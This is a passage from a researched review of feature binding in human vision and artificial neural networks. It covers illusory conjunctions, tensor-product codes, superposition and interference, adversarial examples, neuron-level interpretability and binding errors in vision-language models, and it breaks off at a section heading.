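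The evidence for the shadow has limits. When the digits were farther out in Experiment 1, people were still less accurate on targets just inside a digit, but the estimated rate of illusory conjunctions rose by only 0.8 points, which was not significant. The other letter's position may also have a small effect, because the rate was slightly higher with that letter inside in every experiment that required people to report digits. Henderson and McClelland found illusory conjunctions in another experiment with the digits above and below the centre, far from both letters, so a shadow from a nearby digit cannot be the only cause.

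They conclude that people can normally perceive a few objects at once without mixing up their features, as long as the objects are not too close together and attention is not engaged elsewhere. This claim is weaker than Treisman and Gelade's because it still links binding errors to attention but does not require people to attend to each object in turn.

Brain damage provides some independent evidence that attention matters. Damage to the parietal lobes, towards the top and back of the brain, can disrupt attention to places and lead to Balint's syndrome, in which people have great difficulty seeing more than one object at a time. *The Neuropsychology of Feature Binding and Conscious Perception* describes how these patients combine features of different objects. According to *Interactions between the fovea and the periphery shape misbinding of visual features*, people usually join only features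 that are close together, but parietal damage can lead them to join distant ones. Henderson and McClelland reply that their computer model, which processes a few objects at once, can reproduce the syndrome's effects. The patients' errors therefore do not show that healthy people must attend to objects one by one.

### Does vision separate features at all?

Scholte and de Haan (2025), in *Beyond binding*, reject feature integration theory's assumption that the visual system separates features and later has to join them. They argue that parts of the brain respond to features that naturally occur together, such as the redness, roundness and smoothness of an apple. If the visual system never separates those features, it does not need to join them.

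Part of their evidence comes from patients whose brain damage had seemed to remove a single ability. L.M., the best-known case of motion blindness, could still see slow movement and had trouble with some shapes. M.S., a well-known case of colour blindness, also had trouble recognising objects, faces and textures. In a study of more than 300 stroke patients, de Haan, Scholte and their colleagues tested eight visual features, including colour, shape and motion. They found no consistent link between losing a feature and damage to the area thought to process it. With the same method, they did find the well-established link between damage to early visual areas and loss of part of the visual field.

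Scholte and de Haan also point out that artificial neural networks can recognise objects without a separate step that joins features. In their view, illusory conjunctions arise because experimenters briefly show arbitrary combinations of colour and shape that lack the regularities the visual system normally uses. The errors would then be better evidence of how these displays affect vision than of how vision ordinarily works.

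However, arbitrary combinations alone do not explain the errors. Henderson and McClelland used the same kinds of coloured letters in Experiments 1 and 2, but found illusory conjunctions only when people had to attend to the digits. Finding fewer errors with natural objects would not decide between the theories either, because Treisman and Gelade also expected this, as their example of the blue sun shows.

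Natural regularities also cannot determine every pairing of features. Scholte and de Haan's own example is a red car and a blue bicycle. Cars and bicycles come in both colours, so experience gives little reason to prefer this pairing to a blue car and a red bicycle. People can still tell which colour belongs to which object, so the visual system must get that information from the scene itself.

Perhaps the best reply to Scholte and de Haan is that a brain area can respond to both colour and shape without encoding which colour goes with which shape. Taylor and Xu presented evidence of this at the Vision Sciences Society symposium. Using brain scans, they could identify both the colour and the shape of artificial objects from activity in nearly every region of the ventral pathway, the part of the visual system most involved in recognising objects. But the regions generally did not carry information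 about particular combinations, so the brain seemed to represent colour and shape independently even within the same region. Brain scans average over very large numbers of neurons, so they could miss a small population that does respond to combinations.

Taylor and Xu found that image-recognition networks, unlike the brain, increasingly represented colour and form as combinations in later layers. A network's ability to recognise objects without a separate joining step is therefore weak evidence about how people recognise them. Some networks also make binding errors, as CLIP did with the purple lemon. Arnold (2026) likewise argues in *Suggestions that there is no visual binding problem ignore evidence* that artificial networks do not face the same constraints as biological vision.

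Other work presented at the symposium suggests that separating features may even be useful. Sereno and Han found that artificial networks with separate pathways for an object's identity and location learned faster and were more accurate than networks with a single pathway, and that the advantage grew with the number of objects. Of the features they compared as a basis for binding, location worked best when the features varied independently, which fits the special role Treisman and Gelade gave location.

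Roelfsema and Serre (2026), in *Feature binding in biological and artificial vision*, argue that people generally need binding to perceive whole objects. Roelfsema (2023) had earlier proposed a mechanism for binding. When a person attends to part of an object, the neurons representing that part fire more strongly. The increase then spreads to neurons representing the rest of the object and marks the object's features as belonging together.

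In a reply also titled *Beyond binding*, Scholte and de Haan (2026) accept that the visual system sometimes needs attention and explicit binding. Their examples include clutter, camouflage, partly hidden objects, and tasks that require judging how things are related, such as whose hand is in view. They still maintain that ordinary scenes rarely require this, because the brain's first rapid response already makes many feature combinations available. Experiments on illusory conjunctions cannot settle this disagreement, because they use brief displays of arbitrarily coloured shapes, where both sides expect attention to matter.

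## How distributed representations store and confuse combinations

A network that represents a scene by adding up the activations for its objects can lose information about which features belong together. Suppose it has one unit each for red, green, square and circle, in that order. A red square is (1, 0, 1, 0) and a green circle is (0, 1, 0, 1), so a scene with both is (1, 1, 1, 1). A scene with a green square, (0, 1, 1, 0), and a red circle, (1, 0, 0, 1), is also (1, 1, 1, 1).

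The sum lists the features present but not which ones belong together, so no later layer can recover the pairings. Von der Malsburg calls this the "superposition catastrophe" in *Binding in Models of Perception and Brain Function* and illustrates it with an example Frank Rosenblatt published in 1961. One unit responds to triangles, one to squares, one to anything in the upper half of the visual field and one to anything in the lower half. Suppose an output unit detects a square in the upper half by checking that the "square" and "upper" units are both active. It will also respond to a triangle above a square.

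Most real networks use distributed representations, in which each feature is a pattern over many units and each unit contributes to many features. Distributing the features does not by itself record which ones belong together. Suppose a network represents a scene by adding the patterns r, g, s and c for red, green, square and circle. A red square with a green circle and a red circle with a green square are then both r + g + s + c, whatever numbers the patterns contain. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024) make the same point in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* about a duck perched on a capybara and a capybara perched on a duck.

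They also use "superposition" in its newer sense of storing more features than there are dimensions, so that the patterns have to overlap. The catastrophe does not depend on this overlap. The four features above have four dimensions and do not overlap, yet the network still loses the pairings.

The network loses the pairings between features because its code is purely compositional, meaning that "red" contributes the same pattern whatever object is red. It can keep the pairings only if some units' responses to a combination differ from the sum of their responses to its parts. These units must respond this way before the network adds the objects' patterns together, for example by responding separately to each location in an image.

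### Units for combinations

The simplest remedy is a conjunctive code, which has a separate unit for every combination. With units for red square, red circle, green square and green circle, the two scenes become (1, 0, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1, 0).

The number of units in a conjunctive code grows quickly as features are added, however. Four features with ten values each need 40 units in a compositional code and 10,000 in a conjunctive one. Red squares and red circles also share no units in a conjunctive code, so a readout that learns to detect red from circles learns nothing about red squares. Peters and Kriegeskorte (2021), in *Capturing the objects of vision with neural networks*, add that such a code covers only combinations the network has already learned, whereas people can make sense of new ones, such as a three-legged camel with wings.

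A coarse conjunctive code saves units by making each one respond to several combinations. O'Reilly and Busby (2001), in *Generalizable Relational Binding from Coarse-coded Distributed Representations*, give an example with three colours and three shapes. Two objects that differ in both colour and shape can form 18 scenes, which fall into nine pairs with identical features. Adding one unit to the six feature units separates every pair, whereas a full conjunctive code would need nine units. The extra unit turns on if the scene contains a red circle, a green square or a blue triangle. For example, it turns on for a green square with a red circle but stays off for a red square with a green circle.

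With four colours and four shapes, no single on-off unit can separate every pair. O'Reilly and Busby expect realistic networks to have many coarse units with partly redundant responses, so no unit has to respond to exactly the right set.

They also trained a network to answer questions about two objects on a 4 × 4 grid, such as which object was at a location or whether one object was above the other. Each object combined two of eight features. For familiar objects in new locations, the network was right about 95% of the time after training on about a quarter of the 62,400 possible displays, and about 80% of the time after training on a tenth. For two objects that never appeared in training, accuracy levelled off at about 85%. Some hidden units had learned to respond to combinations of object, location and relation, while others responded to location or object features alone.

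O'Reilly and Busby emphasise that the network needed only 200 hidden units for 62,400 displays, but even 16 on-off units have 65,536 possible patterns. The network's accuracy on new displays is more impressive, because a network that gave every display an arbitrary pattern would not generalise. But every display contained exactly two objects, and O'Reilly and Busby think the brain also needs selective attention to deal with crowded scenes.

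### Tensor products

*Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (Smolensky, 1990) gives a general method for building codes that preserve which features belong together. To bind a colour to a shape, the network multiplies every number in the colour's pattern by every number in the shape's pattern. The results form a matrix called the tensor product, and the representation of a scene is the sum of its objects' matrices.

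Let red be (1, 0), green (0, 1), square (1, 0) and circle (0, 1), with colours along the rows and shapes along the columns. The two scenes are now different matrices:

- **Red square and green circle:** rows (1, 0) and (0, 1)
- **Green square and red circle:** rows (0, 1) and (1, 0)

With these patterns, the tensor product is a conjunctive code with four units. If the patterns are distributed instead, every unit in the matrix can help store every object.

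To check for a red square, the network multiplies each entry of the scene's matrix by the matching entry of the matrix for a red square and adds up the results. Each object in the scene then contributes

(dot product of its colour with red) × (dot product of its shape with square).

With the patterns above, the score is 1 for the scene that contains a red square and 0 for the other scene.

Errors are more likely when the patterns for two colors are similar. If green is (0.8, 0.6), for example, it still has length 1, but its dot product with red is 0.8. In the scene with a green square and a red circle, the green square contributes 0.8 × 1 to the score for a red square, and the red circle contributes 1 × 0. The absent red square therefore scores 0.8, compared with 1 when it is present, so a little noise could make the network report it. If the pattern for blue is at right angles to both red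 and green, an absent blue square scores 0, so the network is much less likely to report it.

The whole 0.8 in this first error comes from the green square and would remain without the circle, so it is not a binding error. A binding error requires similar shapes. If the shapes have a dot product of 0.8 and the colours are at right angles, the green square contributes nothing and the red circle contributes 0.8, so removing the circle removes the error.

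More generally, let c be the dot product of the two colours and s the dot product of the two shapes. The scores for "red square" are

- 1 + cs for the red square and green circle
- c + s for the green square and red circle

The difference between them is (1 − c)(1 − s), where c is the dot product of the two colours and s is the dot product of the two shapes. It is 1 when both dot products are 0, 0.2 when one is 0.8 and the other is 0, and 0.04 when both are 0.8. Objects that are similar in both colour and shape are therefore especially easy to confuse.

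Smolensky calls one pattern in each pair the role and the other its filler. If the network uses a role's own pattern to retrieve its filler, the result also includes the fillers of other roles. For patterns of length 1, each of these extra fillers is multiplied by the dot product of its role with the role used for retrieval. If shapes are the roles, retrieving the square's colour in the second scene gives green plus s times red.

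The network can avoid these intrusions if the role patterns are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. Let square be (1, 0) and circle (0.8, 0.6). The network can retrieve the square's colour exactly by using (1, −4/3) instead of the square's own pattern, because (1, −4/3) has a dot product of 1 with square and 0 with circle. But this pattern is 1.67 times as long as the original, so any random noise in the matrix also comes out 1.67 times as large. Similar role patterns therefore make the pairings harder to read reliably, even though the matrix still contains the information.

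When there are more roles than dimensions, the role patterns cannot all be independent. Smolensky calculates that if the roles are random patterns of N numbers, the typical intrusion shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. The number of bindings that fit before the intrusions add up to the size of the correct filler therefore grows in proportion to √N, and is about 13 for N = 100. This estimate is cautious because it ignores that positive and negative intrusions partly cancel. A tensor product thus fills up gradually, whereas a memory with a fixed number of places cannot hold another item once they are full.

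The main drawback of tensor products is their size. If colours and shapes each have patterns of 100 numbers, the matrix that binds them has 10,000 entries, and binding a third feature of the same size raises this to a million. Wattenberg and Viégas describe later methods that compress the product back to the size of the original patterns, but retrieval is then only approximate. They report mixed evidence on whether trained networks use anything like tensor products.

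A tensor product can also fail to preserve pairings if the designer chooses the wrong roles. Suppose red and green fill a "colour" role, and square and circle fill a "shape" role. A scene with a red square and a green circle then has the same four bindings, and the same sum, as a scene with a red circle and a green square. Smolensky describes this problem for strings of letters. If the roles are "first letter" and "second letter", storing "ab" and "cd" together gives the same representation as storing "ad" and "cb" together. To preserve the pairings, the network has to bind an object's features to each other, or to something that identifies the object, such as its location.

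### Separate subspaces for separate places

Another way to use location is to give each place its own part of the representation, which Greff and colleagues call a slot. The simplest slots are separate groups of units. Slots can also share the same units if each uses different directions, or a different subspace, of the representation. Wattenberg and Viégas write this as

scene = Ax + By,

where x and y are the patterns for two objects, and A and B are matrices that turn them into different directions. If the object on the left always goes through A and the one on the right through B, swapping their colours changes the sum. If A and B are the same, the superposition catastrophe returns.

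Slots require a way to decide which object goes in which slot. Greff and colleagues note that if slots depend on location, an object that moves may change slots, which makes it harder to track. If slots depend on category, the network cannot hold two objects of the same category. Von der Malsburg favours a solution based on timing, in which the neurons for one object fire together and those for another fire at a different moment. This needs no extra neurons, but the groups have to take turns, so only a few fit into the fraction of a second that a quick reaction allows.

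In *Subspace orthogonalization as a mechanism for binding values to space*, Johnston, Fine and colleagues (2022) looked for separate subspaces in the brain activity of macaques. The monkeys chose between two gambles, one on the left of a screen and one on the right. If the brain simply added a pattern for value to a pattern for side, its activity would represent a good gamble, a bad gamble, a left side and a right side, but not which gamble was on which side.

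The researchers analysed 929 neurons in five brain regions involved in reward. For each region, they measured how activity changed with the value of a gamble on the left and of one on the right, then calculated the correlation between the two patterns. A correlation of 1 would mean that the region encoded value identically on both sides and could not bind it to a side in this way. In all five regions, the correlation was below 1 by more than noise alone would explain. In four, it was also above zero, so the subspaces for left and right values partly overlapped.

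Suppose the value patterns for left and right partially overlap, each with length 1 and a dot product of 0.5. A readout trained only on gambles on the left will respond to one on the right at half strength, so it generalises to some extent. But when both gambles are present, each adds half its value to the reading for the other. If the left gamble is worth 2 and the right one 4, the readings are 2 + 2 = 4 for the left and 4 + 1 = 5 for the right. The right gamble still has the higher reading, but by 1 instead of 2, so noise will reverse the choice more often.

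The monkeys were more likely to choose the gamble they valued less in sessions where the subspaces overlapped more, which fits this account. This is only a correlation, and something else, such as a lapse in motivation, might have affected both the neurons and the choices.

### Generalising and telling items apart

In the gambling example, the dot product of 0.5 determines both how far the readout generalises and how much the two values interfere. Kernel models have a similar trade-off, because the responses to whole combinations that cause memorisation leak can also preserve pairings.

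*Bound by semanticity* (Nurisso, Fernando and colleagues, 2025) derives formulas for the trade-off between generalising and telling items apart. Its model holds n items, such as colours, and then receives a probe item. In the generalisation task, the probe is a new random item, and the model must choose the held item closest to it. In the identification task, the probe is one of the n items, and the model must choose that item. The model chooses each item with probability proportional to the item's similarity to the probe.

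In the simplest version, similarity is 1 within a certain distance and 0 beyond it. Let b be the probability that a random item lies within that distance of the probe, and assume b is the same everywhere. If no item is within range, the model guesses.

With two items, the model can go wrong in the identification task only if the other item is also within range, which happens with probability b. It then guesses and is right half the time. In the generalisation task, the model is always right if exactly one item is within range, which happens with probability 2b(1 − b), and otherwise guesses. The accuracies are therefore

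- identification: 1 − b/2
- generalisation: 1/2 + b(1 − b)

When b is close to 0, identification is nearly perfect but generalisation is no better than guessing. Raising b to 1/2 brings generalisation to its maximum of 75% and lowers identification to 75%. Raising it further makes both worse.

For n items, the identification accuracy is

[1 − (1 − b)ⁿ] / (nb).

When n is large, this is about 1/(bn), because roughly bn items are within range and the model has to guess among them. The table gives accuracies calculated from the formulas for a narrow and a wide range.

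| Number of items | Generalisation, b = 0.1 | Identification, b = 0.1 | Generalisation, b = 0.5 | Identification, b = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 59% | 95% | 75% | 75% |
| 4 | 48% | 86% | 55% | 47% |
| 8 | 52% | 71% | 29% | 25% |

The wide range is better for generalisation with two items but much worse with eight, because too many items seem equally close. A model that learned its similarities from small sets of items could therefore do badly at both tasks in a crowded scene.

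Nurisso and colleagues describe the fall in identification as a 1/n collapse in the capacity to process several items, but accuracy from guessing also falls as 1/n. With b = 0.5 and eight items, the model is right 25% of the time, twice as often as guessing. In the limit of many items, it is still 1/b times as accurate as guessing, so it keeps some ability to tell items apart.

The trade-off also depends on the assumption that similarity has a limited range. If a model could compare even the faintest similarities accurately, it could make similarity fall off very steeply with distance and perform both tasks almost perfectly. Nurisso and colleagues argue that real systems cannot do this because of noise, limited numerical precision or units that turn negative values into zero. Their formulas also assume that the items are independent random draws. If some regions are more crowded than others,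 generalisation is worse than the simple formula predicts.

A test of the theory used a small ReLU network that compressed 50 points on a circle into 10 dimensions. When the network was trained on the generalisation task, its generalisation and identification accuracy both rose at first, then generalisation fell while identification kept improving. The network's similarities declined steadily with distance instead of stopping abruptly, so the simple formulas matched only the general shape of the results. Formulas that assumed a steady decline fitted well.

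Nurisso and colleagues also trained an image network on photographs of birds, to identify species and to judge which of two species was more closely related to a third. Giving relatedness more weight in training improved those judgments but made identification worse. This result is weaker evidence for the theory, because giving identification less weight in training may by itself make a network worse at it.

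The tests of larger models checked only whether accuracy was confined to a limited range. Three language models had to say which of two people was born closer to a given year, and they became less accurate as that year moved away from both birth years. Two models that take images as well as text had to find the shape nearest to a red cross, and their accuracy fell when the cross was too far from the shapes. These tests did not measure identification, and none of the main experiments varied the number of items to check the 1/n prediction.

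The theory also treats each item as a single point rather than a combination of features, which Nurisso and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. It can explain why a model mistakes one colour for a similar one, or one whole object for another, but it does not predict when a model will give the square the circle's colour. The tensor-product calculation predicts this, but only for a network that stores its objects as tensor products.

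## Interference between features that rarely met in training

When a network stores more features than it has dimensions, each active feature slightly changes the measured values of others whose patterns overlap with its own. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that small networks learn to store features this way when the features are sparse, that is, absent from most inputs. Storing an extra feature helps on every input that contains it, while overlap mainly hurts performance when several features are active at once. If features occur independently, each in 1% of inputs, any given pair occurs together in only 0.01% of inputs.

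The overlaps can also be small. A space with n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to each other, but the number of directions that are nearly at right angles grows exponentially with n.

The networks in these experiments compress a list of features and then try to reconstruct it:

h = Wx, output = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Here x lists the strength of every feature, and h is a shorter list that represents them all. Each column of W is one feature's direction in h. To estimate a feature's strength, the network takes the dot product of h with that feature's direction and adds a bias from b. With the ReLU, a negative bias works as a threshold.

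Elhage and colleagues gave one such network five features of differing importance and two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the network put the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four of them in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, spaced evenly like the corners of a pentagon.

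Superposition doesn't guarantee that a network represents every feature. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) describes a partial phase in which some features overlap and the network leaves others out, even though all are equally important. In the toy models of *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025), more frequent features tended to be better represented, and most features had vectors with a length close to either 1 or 0. A rare feature may therefore be missing altogether.

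### Five features in two dimensions

Suppose a network detects five features in photographs and represents them as directions 72 degrees apart, in the order cow, grass, football, beach, water. Each feature's reading is the sum of the cosines of the angles between its direction and the directions of the features present.

| In the picture | Cow | Grass | Football | Beach | Water |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
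| Cow | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| Cow and grass | 1.31 | 1.31 | −0.50 | −1.62 | −0.50 |
| Cow and beach | 0.19 | −0.50 | −0.50 | 0.19 | 0.62 |

With a threshold of 0.35, the network reads a lone cow correctly, because the false readings for grass and water are only 0.31. It also reads a cow on grass correctly. But cow and beach are 144 degrees apart, so when they appear together, each weakens the other's reading to 0.19, and both add to the reading for water, which lies between them. The network misses both and reports water, which isn't in the picture. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* gives a similar example, in which a network that stores five concepts in two neurons might read "dog" and "heart" together as "apple".

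Interference differs from a binding error because the network reports a feature that nothing in the picture has. It also differs from the superposition catastrophe, which can occur without overlapping patterns. The commercial labelling service that missed a cow on a beach did report the beach, so its mistake doesn't match interference either.

A better readout can't always correct the error. The patterns for cow and beach add up to exactly the pattern for water at 62% of full strength. If water can appear at that strength, say because a picture shows only a little of it, that picture has the same representation as one of a cow on a beach, and no readout can tell them apart. If every feature is either absent or at full strength, a more complicated readout could use the length of the pattern to distinguish cow and beach from water.

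How often this arrangement causes errors depends on which features occur together. Of the ten possible pairs, five are neighbours and cause no errors, while the other five fail like the cow and the beach. Suppose every training picture contains either one feature or two neighbours, except for one picture in a thousand that contains a distant pair. The network then reads 99.9% of the training pictures correctly. If it later receives pictures that each contain two features chosen at random, its accuracy falls to 50%, even though all five features were common in training. As with a shortcut, the training examples that would reveal the problem are rare.

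### Correlations shape the arrangement

A network could reduce its training errors by placing features that often occur together close to each other. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) studied how correlations in real data affect the arrangement of features. They listed which of 10,000 common words appeared in each passage of Wikipedia text, then trained networks like those of Elhage and colleagues to compress and reconstruct the lists.

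The model gave overlapping directions to some words that tended to occur together, which made them easier to reconstruct when they did. For example, "December" raised the reading for "Christmas". If all the months were present, their effects on "Christmas" nearly cancelled. The directions for the months formed a circle, because each month occurs most often with the ones close to it in the calendar.

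Prieto and colleagues explain why training can favour such an arrangement. If a network relies on thresholds to remove interference, each feature needs a direction of length close to 1, so the squared weights add up to roughly the number of features. If the features are correlated strongly enough to vary along only m independent directions, the network can reconstruct them with squared weights that add up to m. For 10,000 words and 200 dimensions, the total would be about 10,000 with thresholds and 200 with correlations. Real text only approximates this ideal, but a tight limit on dimensions or a penalty on large weights still pushes a network towards using correlations.

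The drawback is clearest for words connected with the Beatles. These words were too rare for the network to give them nearly independent directions. In ordinary passages, the R² for "Beatles" and the band members' surnames was above 0.5, but when one of these words was the only input, its R² was close to zero. Context improved the reconstruction in 81% of the validation passages containing "Beatles". The network was therefore recovering the word largely from the words around it. A threshold usually prevented the opposite error, reporting "Beatles" when only the surnames were present.

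This is fairly direct evidence that a trained network can store a feature in a way that works only when the features that usually accompanied it in training are also present. But a passage with a single word is an extreme test, and the network only had to compress and reconstruct lists. Prieto and colleagues note more generally that interference will be imperfectly aligned with the signal when correlations differ from those in training. They don't measure how much an ordinary change in the text would reduce accuracy.

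Correlated features can end up at right angles instead of close together. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, trained small classifiers on data in which evidence for certain pairs of classes tended to appear together. The classifiers put the directions for these pairs at right angles. The arrangement may depend on the task. A network reconstructing a list of words can use one word as evidence for another, whereas a classifier choosing between two classes does worse if evidence for one also counts towards the other. Both arrangements suit the correlations in the training data.

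### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that a model gives a different answer, although the correct answer has not changed. Stevinson and colleagues argue that these alterations can exploit superposition by activating features in combinations that natural data never produce. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) adds that a negative bias removes interference only while the total stays within limits, and an attacker can exceed those limits by choosing features whose small contributions all push in the same direction. The mathematical results that make superposition plausible guarantee recovery only with high probability under random conditions, so they don't cover features that an attacker chooses deliberately.

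To test the idea, Stevinson and colleagues built a task with an exact rule for the correct label. Each input contained numbers that served as evidence for k classes, and the correct label was the class with the largest total. A linear network had to compress the input to m dimensions before choosing a class. Because the rule was exact, the researchers could check that altering an input had changed the network's answer without changing the correct one.

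When m equalled k, the network gave each class a direction at right angles to the others, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. With m fixed, the network became easier to attack as the number of classes grew. In another experiment, the researchers forced one class's direction to stay at right angles to the rest. Attacks that turned one of the other classes into another then did not change the inputs of the class kept at right angles.

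These results are stronger evidence than the close match between the attacks and the theory. To turn class i into class j, the theory says that the best small change to the input is proportional to

Wₑᵀ(wⱼ − wᵢ),

where Wₑ compresses the input and wᵢ and wⱼ are the directions that the readout uses for the two classes. The attacks had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with this prediction. But the formula is also the gradient of the difference between the two classes' scores, and the attack method works by following a gradient. We would expect a close match in any linear network, with or without superposition.

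Correlations in the data also affected whether an attack on one network worked on another. When the evidence for different classes was uncorrelated, networks with different random initializations arranged the classes differently, and 5% of attacks transferred. When the classes were correlated in pairs, 33% transferred. When the correlations linked all the classes in a circle, the networks learned almost the same arrangement, and 98% transferred. A weakness that comes from the training data may therefore appear in every model trained on similar data.

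Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers on small photographs, with a narrow layer before the readout. An attack that changed the model's classification from "truck" to "car" also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship". The overlaps between the readout's class directions predicted these side effects. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the average correlation between predicted and actual side effects was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the correlation fell from 0.61 at 20 dimensions to 0.34 at 100.

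The highest correlations come from unusual networks. Squeezing ten classes into two dimensions lowered ordinary accuracy from 89.3% to 58.7%. But penalizing large weights is a standard training technique, and increasing that penalty produced a similar overlap without a narrow layer. At the weakest penalty, 29 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the representation, and the correlation was 0.14. At the strongest, six dimensions were enough, and the correlation was 0.79.

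The correlations describe what successful attacks do but don't measure how often attacks succeed. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient but not necessary to make a network vulnerable, since an attack exploits whichever weakness needs the smallest change. The attacks show that harmful combinations exist, but attackers search for them. An ordinary shift in the data would produce them only by accident, so the attacks don't show that they will often occur in use.

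For large language models, the evidence is less direct. Llama 3 8B scores more than 128,000 tokens (words and word pieces) from a representation with 4,096 dimensions. The directions it uses to score them cannot all be at right angles, so some of them must overlap. But overlap alone doesn't establish that the model mishandles unfamiliar combinations, because the overlaps may be small or the model may have learned to compensate for them.

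### Neurons with one main job

Researchers long thought superposition was the main reason some neurons seem to respond to several unrelated things. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) argued that they had misread the evidence. The best-known example was a neuron in the image network InceptionV1 that responded to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects V-shaped outlines, and IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* reports that it also responds to V-shaped flames and fox faces.

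Cammarata also trained versions of an improved InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller networks covered broader categories rather than combining unrelated features. For example, one neuron covered many kinds of car, which larger networks divided among several neurons. Broader categories are therefore an alternative to superposition when a network has too few neurons.

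Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. A pole is either the positive or the negative side of a neuron's activation. Another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. These figures come from a preliminary audit, and Cammarata says they depend on what counts as one job and how weak an activation researchers include. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects that Cammarata's essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely.

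Other studies support the broader claim that individual neurons are useful units. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that a model's computations can be described as sparsely with neurons as with the features found by sparse autoencoders, models trained to break activations into simpler parts. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what each neuron adds to a model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B activated on prompts about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on prompts about the author of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it promoted the word "John". In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

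These findings are good evidence against the idea that language models routinely pack unrelated features into the same neuron. They provide much less evidence about overlap elsewhere in the network. Shone and Dunlap (2026) explain in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that a neuron multiplies one fixed vector by its activation and adds the result to the residual stream, the list of numbers that carries information between layers. Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons in each layer but only 4,096 dimensions in this stream, so the neurons' vectors have to overlap.

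Suppose each of the five photographic features has its own neuron, which represents nothing else, and the five neurons add their vectors to a two-dimensional stream. A cow on a beach still gives the next layer a reading of 0.62 for water. To test directly for this failure in a large model, researchers would need to activate features that seldom occur together and check whether later neurons respond to a feature that is absent. In Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, Nanda raises the related concern that understanding neurons one at a time does not guarantee understanding what they do in combination.

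The number of neurons active at once affects the risk of interference. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) describes neurons as sparse. In one of its tests, keeping only the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the parts of a Qwen model selected for each token raised the model's loss by just 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit on added loss to 23 open models and found that larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the number per token rose about twentyfold. More active neurons create more opportunities for interference, but larger models also have wider residual streams, so the count alone does not show that interference gets worse.

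Weak activations may indicate the kind of overlap that Prieto and colleagues describe. Cammarata's "Titanic" neuron responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, much as "December" raises the reading for "Christmas". Counting only strong activations makes such a neuron look more selective, but weak responses can still add up. If the overlap reflects which things usually occur together, it will help in familiar contexts and may mislead the model when several things that usually occur with the Titanic appear without it.

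## Binding errors in vision-language models

A vision-language model takes a picture and a written question and answers in text. If the model represents "red" in much the same way whatever object is red, it should have trouble with pictures of several objects, and the trouble should depend on which features the objects share. *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models* (Campbell, Rane and colleagues, 2024) tested this on four leading models of the time: GPT-4v, GPT-4o, Gemini Ultra 1.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.5.

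The first experiment used visual search, the task behind much of the evidence for feature integration theory. One condition tested whether the models could detect a green circle among red circles. The other tested whether they could detect a combination of colour and shape, a green L among red Ls and green Ts. Each display contained 4 to 50 distractors (non-target items). Every model had perfect accuracy in the green circle search, regardless of the number of red circles. In the green L search, accuracy was about 90% with five objects and fell steeply as the number grew.

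The number of objects therefore cannot explain the errors by itself. But the two searches also require different amounts of visual detail. A green spot stands out even in a blurred picture, where an L and a T look alike.

In a counting task, accuracy was very high with up to five objects and dropped sharply with six or more. The models counted best when every object had its own colour and shape, and worst when all were identical. Campbell and colleagues attribute this to interference between objects that share features. However, identical objects have no differing colours or shapes to exchange, so miscounting them is not a binding error in the strict sense.

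The description task comes closer to testing binding. The models had to list the colour and shape of every object in scenes of 8 to 15 objects. Campbell and colleagues counted each scene's "feature triplets", which are sets of three objects in which one pair shares a feature and another pair shares a different one. A green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle form a triplet, and a model that mixed up their features might report a yellow X. The models made more errors on scenes with more triplets.

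The error measure also counted omitted objects and misread shapes, so not every error was an illusory conjunction. A model could also report a yellow X by combining only the green X and the yellow triangle. The number of triplets therefore measures how much the objects share features, not how many wrong pairings are possible. *Diagnosing Dense Same-Class Attribute Misbinding in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a more specific test, with questions such as "What color is the leftmost car?" about pictures of several cars. Researchers can then check whether a wrong answer is the colour of another car.

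Campbell and colleagues also tried splitting a crowded picture into separate ones. In an analogy task, the models had to choose which of two pairs of objects matched a third pair, for instance because the objects in each pair had the same shape but different colours. When each pair had its own picture, GPT-4v's accuracy rose from 91% to 99% on the analogies and from 85% to 100% on naming all the features. Gemini Ultra 1.5 improved only from 56% to 60% on the analogies, although it named all the features correctly either way, so its main difficulty was evidently with the analogy itself.

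### Newer models

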